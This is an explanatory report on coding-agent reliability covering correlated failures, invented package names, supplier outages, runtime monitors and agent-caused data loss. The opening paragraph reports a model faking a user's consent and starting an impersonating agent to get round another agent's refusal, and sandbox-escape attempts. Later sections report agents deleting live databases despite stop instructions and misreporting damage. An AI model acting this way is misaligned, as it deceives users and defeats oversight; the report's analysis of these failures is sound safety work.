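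In some workarounds inside Anthropic, Fable 5.1 falsely claimed that a person had given consent. One deletion required the user's explicit approval, so Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user approved it. In another case, a second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from a person. Fable 5.1 started a new agent with instructions that impersonated the user, but a safeguard blocked the command. A less capable model might have stopped at either check.

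More capable models don't necessarily overreach more. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, yet it less often tried to leave its sandbox. Capability seems to determine what a model could do if it ignored a limit, while training strongly influences how often it tries to ignore one. In August, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the hacking-test incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the November models.

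There is fairly good evidence that failures are becoming rarer for a given amount of work, though nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the models. The evidence that failures are becoming more serious is weaker, because the most serious cases come from tests with safeguards switched off, and none led to a known major loss. Even if failures are rarer on average, the remaining ones may happen together, which is more likely if stronger models make the same mistakes.

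## Whether separate agents fail at the same time

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a coding agent that has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure on any given day. On average, one agent a day will cause a failure, whether or not the failures are related. If the agents fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 10 million, or roughly once every 27,000 years. If every failure has one shared cause, all 1,000 agents fail together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days.

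Engineers call the second pattern common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail on the same input or event because of a shared cause. Most real systems fall between the two extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the mix with β, the share of failures that come from the shared cause. If β is 10%, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 companies fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Such a day is about 1,000 times as likely as a day with ten independent failures.

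Agents can fail together by making the same mistake when they receive the same input, which researchers can test in a laboratory, or by going wrong on the same day because something happens to all of them. Identical mistakes can also cause failures at the same time once they are in finished code. If agents had written the date-filter error described earlier into the software of 1,000 shops on 1,000 different days, every shop's report for a given month would still omit the last day's orders.

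### A 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming is meant to make a system more reliable than the individual programs in it. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. This works well only if different teams' programs fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 paper. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program without communicating, and on a million random inputs the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

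In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, which describes a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 yes-or-no outputs. It fails on an input if any output differs from a reference program's.

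The researchers combined five tools (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models and three programming languages, and each of the 69 combinations wrote one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Of the 21 that didn't qualify, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output. All 48 qualifying programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

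To find out how often independent programs would fail together, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i failed. The chance that no program fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), called P₀. The chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ × (the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other programs)

and two or more fail on any other input. Over a million inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is therefore

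μ = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) = 115.36

The observed number was 429. With a standard deviation of 10.74, this gives

z = (429 − 115.36) / 10.74 ≈ 29.20

so the observed count is about 29 standard deviations above what independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence was 2.576.

The programs had 429 coincident failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently, but this ratio understates how closely the faulty programs resembled one another. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 combined, so some of its failures were bound to coincide with other programs' failures by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, about 30 would be expected, but the Rust programs by themselves produced 419.

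Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different tools had identical failures almost as often (87 of 158) as pairs from the same tool (34 of 52). The published counts are consistent with a single group of 16 programs with identical failures, eight in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal, plus one other matching pair.

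The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

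Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains a smaller group of failures, in which programs measured an angle in a way that the specification allowed but that gave different results in very close cases. It doesn't explain the circle mistake, because the question about the three points has one correct answer and the programs used the wrong formula. Clearer specifications would therefore remove only some of the shared failures.

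None of Codex's 11 programs failed, so the circle mistake is common but not universal. Each combination wrote only one program, so the experiment can't show whether the same agent would repeat the mistake. It also covers only one specification, so it can't show how often different agents make the same mistakes in ordinary business software, where few tasks depend on geometry.

### How much voting helps

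Although the programs did not fail independently, combining them still helped. The researchers tested every group of three programs and counted a group as failing whenever at least two of its programs were wrong.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

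Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting removed two thirds of the failures and protected very well against the one bad program. But most of the improvement came from outvoting that program, since discarding it would have lowered the mean from 387 to about 173.

Independence would have helped far more. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, which together would produce about 115 coincident failures by chance. A group of three contains three pairs, so its expected number of failures would be about

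3 × 115.36 / 1,128 ≈ 0.31

per million inputs, and the actual mean was more than 400 times as high. Where two of the three programs contained the circle mistake, the vote chose the wrong answer every time the mistake mattered.

Human programmers also failed together, so the result doesn't show that agents are worse in this respect. The practical difference is that a handful of models write code for many companies at once.

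### Evidence from more models and tasks

A larger study tested whether the pattern holds beyond one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. They used five languages and three styles of prompt, and took five samples from each combination. They excluded problems that nearly every program solved or failed, then discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests.

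The researchers compared programs in pairs. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, they would share 1.6 failures on average by chance. The score measures how many standard deviations the actual overlap is above the average expected by chance, so these two programs would score 3 if they failed the same four tests. The average score across all pairs was 2.04, and in a typical problem about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

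On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise occurred because the problems had about twice as many edge-case tests, and the highest possible score grows with the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures can score at most 3 on ten tests, but over 4 on twenty.

Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of that gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Mixing models is therefore the most useful kind of variety, but it achieves less than half of the possible gain. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the stronger model alone.

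Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that test results can make mistakes look more varied than they are. In one problem, which required deciding whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of using overall quantities, such as the grid's size, without looking at where the values were.

The study used models that wrote a program in one attempt and could not test and repair their work as an agent can. It also left out the largest models of its time. Testing would probably catch some of the shared faults, but not those that an agent repeats in its own test, as in the date-filter example. The 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified discussed earlier could test and repair their work, yet all of them failed the same 55 of 500 tasks.

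### Hard inputs or shared flaws

Two programs can fail together without sharing any flaw, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let d be the chance that a program fails on a particular input. If two programs fail independently on each input, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen one is

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs independently fails on half of the hard inputs but never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.0025% as the share of inputs on which both fail, but the true share is 0.25%, which is 100 times as high.

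When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This finding comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models, as reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of test results, covering 72 and 451 models, and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the apparent correlation between models then shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

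Correcting for difficulty can also hide a shared flaw. An analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the flaw will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost vanished, but it returned when other companies' models were added for comparison. They conclude that a measured correlation depends on which models and questions the analyst includes, and on what the analyst counts as independent.

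The same objection applies to the z-score of 29, because the 1986 formula assumes that all inputs are equally hard. The objection is much weaker against the identical failures. If the sixteen programs had failed independently on hard inputs, each would have missed a somewhat different set of them, and the other programs would have missed some too. In the experiment, the sixteen programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 27 programs made no mistakes. The researchers also read the code and found the recurring formula.

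When two programs fail together, the cause matters little to someone who relies on the software, but it does affect the remedy. A company can work around one model's blind spot by adding a different model, but that won't help much if the task is hard for every model.

### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

Ross and colleagues raise the possibility that progress makes common-mode failure more likely, though they studied simulated financial markets, not coding. Seven models each decided how to trade in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely each pair of models moved together in their remaining behaviour.

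More capable pairs were more alike, and a pair from the same company was not significantly more alike than a pair from different companies. The average of many models also had a limit to its stability. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding models could remove at most about half of the variance.

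Similar behaviour was harmless, and even useful, while the models had accurate information. In simulated markets where all the AI traders used the same model, prices stayed closer to true values when there were more AI traders. But when every trader received the same false commentary about the asset, prices in all-AI markets strayed five to seven times as far from true values as prices in markets of random traders.

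This is weak evidence about coding agents. The remaining behaviour that the researchers compared was not necessarily wrong, and they say it is an open question whether the pattern holds in other fields. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. Only about three pairs could have been two models from the same company, which is too few to show that the company makes no difference.

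The coding evidence partly points the other way, since Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This may be because weak models share simple errors that strong models avoid. The strong models' remaining errors could still become more alike as companies adopt more similar training methods, but neither study tests this for current coding agents.

Using several copies of the same model is clearly a poor source of variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which concerns forecasting, the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.679. The effective number of independent forecasters among ten such agents is

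10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

Ten agents trading together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%). The correlation may be different for coding tasks, but the formula shows how quickly the benefit of adding copies shrinks.

### Package names that several models invent

Models from different companies also make up some of the same names for software packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that a developer can install with one command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register a made-up name and publish malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. An otherwise harmless error shared by several models could then expose their users to the same attack at the same time.

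The newest measurements are in the November 2026 version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) each answered almost 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In 2024, a study using the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models have improved much more than the best commercial ones.

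All five models invented 104 of the same package names. An earlier version of the study reported 127, but Churilov rechecked every name against the live registries and removed, among other errors, names that were correct in the code but differed from the name of the package. The 104 are under 5% of the 2,282 different names invented, but the models repeated them so often that they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

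Two models from the same company were not more alike here either. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku shared 17.6% of their combined list of invented package names, below the 21.9% average for all pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, at 34.2%. Churilov suggests that models pick up the same wrong names from tutorials that refer to a package informally, or apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. One company's later training would not remove such an error from its competitors' models.

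A backup model from the same family may offer little protection. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found that about 84% of the main model's failures recurred when the backup came from the same family. The low overlap between the two Claude models is consistent with this, because two models can both invent a package in reply to the same question but give it different names. An attacker needs the names to match, but a backup fails the developer if it invents any package at all.

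So far, few attackers seem to have used these names. Of the 2,282 names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Only one of the 104 shared names was registered, and its package was empty. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, with no detectable effect, although the study could have detected only a large one. More worryingly, the models still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

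Attackers also can't use some of the shared names, because four belong to a part of npm that only one organisation can use and PyPI blocks others. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before recommending a package. When such an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it receives an error and can correct itself. But once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

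### Faults that reached many users at once

The clearest real cases of many coding agents going wrong at the same time come from supplier faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to a blog post by Winsome Marketing, about 30% of Claude Code users received at least one degraded response from one of these bugs, which affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% at its peak.

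In March and April 2026, Anthropic introduced three more faults through changes to Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* explains that the company first lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. A second change was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug described by Willison (2026) caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse when combined with other instructions.

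| Period | Fault | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| August to early September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Some of Claude's responses |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Claude Code |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Claude Code sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | Instruction to write less | Claude Code on three models |
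| 29 September 2026 | Outage of about an hour | Claude Code, the Claude app and the interface for developers |

Users noticed the 2026 faults long before Anthropic explained them. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". An outside developer, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before investigating it. InfoQ (2026) says Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every detail of that audit, but the symptoms match closely.

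Anthropic's tests missed all three faults. According to InfoQ, employees were using different versions of the product, the deletion bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If an agent passes half its tests, engineers looking for a fall of three percentage points would need about 4,400 separate runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A fall of that size would add 30,000 failures to every million tasks.

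The faults also overlapped, and each affected different users at different times. Anthropic says the reports were at first hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". A common-mode failure can therefore go unnoticed if each user sees only a slightly worse agent.

The 2026 faults were incidental, since Anthropic fixed them without retraining a model. They support both the engineering view of what causes failures and the concern that many users depend on one supplier. They also show that counting the models in use does not fully measure that dependence. The Decoder reports that the developer interface was unaffected, so a company using the same Claude models through a different harness would have avoided all three faults.

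Claude Status (2026), Anthropic's page for reporting outages, records errors in the Claude app, Claude Code and the interface for developers from 14:00 UTC on 29 September 2026. A second problem then stopped many users from signing in or starting coding sessions, and most services had recovered by 14:59. Changing the harness would not have helped customers, who needed another company's model to keep working. An outage mostly stops agents from acting, so it is less dangerous than a fault that makes them act wrongly, though an agent that stops partway through a database change could leave that change half finished.

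These cases show that one supplier's fault can affect many coding-agent users at once. The documented harm was poor code, lost time and interrupted work, with no sign of widespread data loss. All five incidents in the table involve Anthropic, which published accounts of them, so they don't show whether its products fail more often than its competitors' do.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, analyse how much worse such a fault could be in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a bad update as a shock that reaches every agent built on the same model. In their mathematical model, adding more agents does not reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a floor, because all the agents are exposed to the same shock. This result follows from their assumptions, and their numbers are illustrative. They explain why the total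 loss could be large but do not estimate how likely a large loss is.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 looked to many people like a common-mode failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes them. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

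The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI or agents had not caused its outage. The other companies gave the Associated Press no further details, so it isn't publicly known whether an agent wrote any of the code involved. But several failures within a week are not evidence of a shared cause, since independent failures also cluster by chance.

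At least one of the outages was indirectly connected with AI. AI tools had helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after this work. The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, the shared event was an urgent warning that led many organisations to change their systems at the same time. Coding agents could add to this risk if many companies used them to install the same fix in the same week, even if the agents shared no flaw.

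## Whether review, permissions and backups contain the damage

An agent's error does lasting harm only if it gets past several barriers, whether one agent fails or a thousand fail on the same day. A developer or a monitoring program may detect the mistake, a permission may block the command, or a backup may restore what the agent destroyed. The engineering view and the built-in view disagree mainly about how much gets past these barriers.

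### Developers who notice and object

Only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.33%) that Tang and colleagues studied showed how the breakdown ended. Of those, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.52% with the developer taking over, and 2.99% with the agent correcting itself. The other breakdowns may also have been resolved, because developers complain when something is wrong but seldom confirm a fix.

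Tang and colleagues argue that most breakdowns do little harm because developers catch mistakes before they spread, not because agents are safe. They expect continuous review to become harder to sustain as developers delegate longer tasks. In the login case described earlier, watching the agent helped only partly. The developer noticed the first mistake only after the data was gone, but an error message revealed the second in time, and the developer told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

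The 91.49% figure supports this argument less than it seems to. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so mistakes the agent fixed first would rarely appear. The benchmark runs avoid this problem because no person took part. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives about 1,617 runs with an error, 27% of which succeeded. Many of the errors may have been minor, but agents evidently correct themselves more often than the session logs show.

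The logs also can't show what would have happened if nobody had been watching. The closest comparison is between editors and the command line, where developers tend to delegate more. When an agent damaged a system, the damage went beyond the code or task at hand in 16% of cases in editors and 41% on the command line. Most of this wider damage affected the project itself, for example when an agent saved work to the wrong branch. The published percentages imply about 2.1 cases of wider damage per 100 command-line sessions and 1.3 per 100 editor sessions. Per developer message, however, the command line had slightly fewer (16 per 10,000, compared with 19). The agents and tasks also differed, as noted earlier, so the comparison is only weak evidence that closer supervision prevents damage.

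The concern about scale is easier to support. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes per change, reading them all would have required about 26 full-time reviewers in May and more than 300 in September. Reviewers who save time by relying on the agent's own report may approve work that the agent never did.

### How soon an error becomes visible

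Zhao and colleagues also recorded when each failed run went wrong. They counted in steps, each consisting of some reasoning and one action.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign of trouble, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In the median run, the agent had one step in which to recover. This is less than the five steps between the first two medians because many runs left the agent no steps and a minority left it many. In 239 of the 1,184 runs, it had more than ten.

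In the run mentioned earlier, in which an agent built a website in the wrong place, the mistake took unusually long to surface. GPT-5, in the Terminus2 harness, had to build the site inside an existing Git repository (a project folder that keeps a history of saved changes). At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into it with the "cd" command. The terminal printed nothing, which the agent took as success. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command leaves the agent in its current folder without an error. By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page of the site there. The terminal showed an error only at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to Git and the folder was not a repository. A developer glancing at the screen in between would have seen an agent steadily writing web pages.

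The one-step window applies to agents working alone. A developer who saw the error at step 23 could still have had the files moved to the right place. Timing matters much more for deletions, because the decisive error may itself do the damage.

The researchers also tested whether a second model could detect failures during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of each record and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no recovery. Across 2,659 partial records from 600 runs, it caught 18.2% of the failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery. The requirements helped most with ignored instructions, where detection rose from 3% to 22%, because a checker cannot detect that an agent has broken a rule it was never given itself.

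When the checker did raise an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but half of the runs in this test had failed. In ordinary work, more of the alarms would be false. If one run in ten were beyond recovery and the checker flagged 2.5% of the healthy ones, the share of correct alarms would be

(0.1 × 0.288) / (0.1 × 0.288 + 0.9 × 0.025) ≈ 56%

Checking finished work is easier. The detector described earlier caught 87% of unfaithful claims in agents' reports, though it used a much newer model and could read the whole record.

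### Automatic corrections at Meta

Meta has tried correcting its agents while they work. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often the agents in the company's code editor misbehaved. Over five weeks, a model classified about 29% of nearly 43,000 sampled trajectories as having at least one of four problems.

| Problem | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 15.95% |
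| Repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly | 14.02% |
| Making changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.21% |

The correction system, also called Wink, has a second model read the record at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If that model finds a problem, the harness adds advice hidden from the developer to the agent's next input. For example, one agent ignored a request to use a particular review tool, then used it after receiving a reminder.

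The agent recovered in 90.93% of conversations that received one correction and 79.07% of those that received several. The first figure is inflated because it includes only conversations in which the system found no further problem to correct. Combining the two groups gives 85%. To count as recovered, the agent only had to make progress and avoid repeating the same problem in the next 15 steps, as judged by another model. Some agents would have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that corrections sometimes arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem.

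The comparisons with uncorrected agents are therefore more informative. In one, the checks found misbehaviour 15.14% of the time with corrections and 18.61% without, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day experiment that split Meta's traffic in half, corrections reduced the number of times engineers stepped in per session by only 4.2%. Engineers also step in for reasons that Wink is not designed to detect, and a correction can lead an agent to stop and ask the developer what to do.

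These results come from one company's tools and may not apply elsewhere. They suggest that automatic advice saves some effort but can't replace firm limits. In a sample of failed recoveries, the most common reason for failure was that the agent ignored the advice (37%). The second model also reads the record only after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent damage done by a single command.

### Three accidents

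In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It could do so because its development work and the live application shared a database. The instruction to stop existed only in the conversation, so no software enforced it. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

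The second accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day, 25 April 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting service, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and a single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

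Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Customers were arriving at the rental firms to collect cars, but their bookings had disappeared, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since recovered the data, so accounts that describe it as permanently lost are out of date. Tom's Hardware quotes a message from Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April.

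Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, and quoted a statement in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Both accounts can be true, since a customer may be unable to see or use the offsite copies. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

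Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane claimed that every Railway token was unrestricted, while Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project and that this one had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious. But a token limited to one project doesn't restrict what a program can do within that project. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the web addresses of its live service, a project token might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation is therefore reasonable even if Abdelwahab's description is accurate.

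Crane is the better source for what happened at PocketOS, and Railway for how its own storage works. Both had an interest in how people understood the accident, because Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. They agree on the most important technical point, that deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

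The third accident is less well documented, because the original Reddit post has disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. In InternetUA's fuller account, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software for analysing stock options and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files.

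The agent cleared out the old test copy with a cleanup script it had written, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when only about 7,300 should have been deleted. It also destroyed the contents of the local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and says Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. Neither SC Media UK nor InternetUA reports a response from Anthropic. Unlike the agent in the Replit case, this one reported the damage promptly.

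Other companies' agents have caused similar losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that Codex had deleted about 240 gigabytes of data after the user asked it to move source code to another drive. The user had earlier redirected standard Windows folders, such as Downloads, to that drive.

### Which limits would have worked

Ordinary access limits would probably have stopped all three main accidents, and two of the three victims recovered their data anyway.

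| Accident | Limit that would have blocked the deletion | Cost of that limit | Did a usable copy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A separate database for development | An extra step to apply database changes to the live application | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that could only manage web addresses | Almost none, since the task did not require deleting anything | Yes, at the hosting service |
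| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Read-only access to the live files | The developer has to move finished repairs into the live project | No remote copy of the project |

Requiring approval would have been less dependable. Crane would presumably have refused a request that said it would delete a volume holding live data. But according to the agent's later explanation, it had guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, so its request might have described a harmless cleanup. In the September case, the developer had asked the agent to rebuild the test copy, so a request to run a script that cleared it would have looked routine. To spot the danger, the developer would have had to read the script and know that the folder contained junctions. Read-only access would have blocked the deletion even if both the agent and the developer had misunderstood the folder.

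A sandbox must also block access to the files it is supposed to protect. The test copy in September was meant to keep the live files safe, but the junctions in it led outside the copy. A container or virtual machine with no access to the live folder would have kept the test separate from the live files.

The PocketOS case also shows why it can be misleading to count precautions. Suppose an agent has sent a destructive command, the chance that nothing blocks it is 1 in 100, and the chance that the backup then fails is also 1 in 100. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance of a permanent loss is

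0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. But if the same command deletes the backup along with the data, the second factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 1 in 100. The local Git repository in the September case had the same weakness, because the agent could delete it along with the files it was supposed to protect. A backup should therefore be somewhere the agent's account can't delete it.

Instructions were the weakest barrier. In all three cases, the developer or the product had given the agent a rule that should have prevented the damage. Crane concluded that the instructions a vendor writes for its agent "are advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement must come from the systems the agent connects to. The accidents support this conclusion, which is also the engineering view's main practical claim. They do not show how often access limits succeed, because news outlets rarely report cases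 in which an agent tried to delete a database and was denied access.

As the date-filter example showed, access limits offer little protection against bad edits to files the agent is allowed to change. A backup helps only after someone notices the problem, and restoring the old file brings back the original bug. Careful review and independent tests are the main defences, but they are also the ones that require more work as agents produce more code.

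### What the limits cost

Asking for approval before every action quickly becomes impractical. Anthropic found that Claude Code took about ten actions per prompt on average, so a developer who sent 30 prompts a day would have to approve about 300 actions. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, one user complained about the product's list of permitted commands because "almost everything requires manual confirmation". Developers who tire of the requests may approve them without reading them or turn them off.

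Asking only before irreversible actions would interrupt the developer much less often. Anthropic classified about 0.8% of tool calls as apparently irreversible. If that share applied to this developer's work, only two or three of the 300 actions would need approval. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise beforehand. A program that checked only the command would probably have classed the September cleanup as routine.

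Limits on access hinder an agent most when its job is to change a live system. An agent that can only read a company's database can suggest a repair during an outage, but a person has to carry it out. Companies can reduce this problem by granting wider access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. In the PocketOS and September cases, the agent was supposed to be working on test material, so tighter limits would have interfered very little with its work.

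Delayed deletion probably offers the best trade-off. With Railway's 48-hour delay, agents can still delete things without asking, and the hosting service only has to store the deleted data for two more days. The delay also protects customers who have never thought about the risk. It doesn't help if nobody notices the loss within two days, or if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it. Backups cover some of those cases, but restoring one loses whatever changed since it was made. Restoring a nightly backup loses half a day's work on average, but the copy that PocketOS first had to use was three months old.
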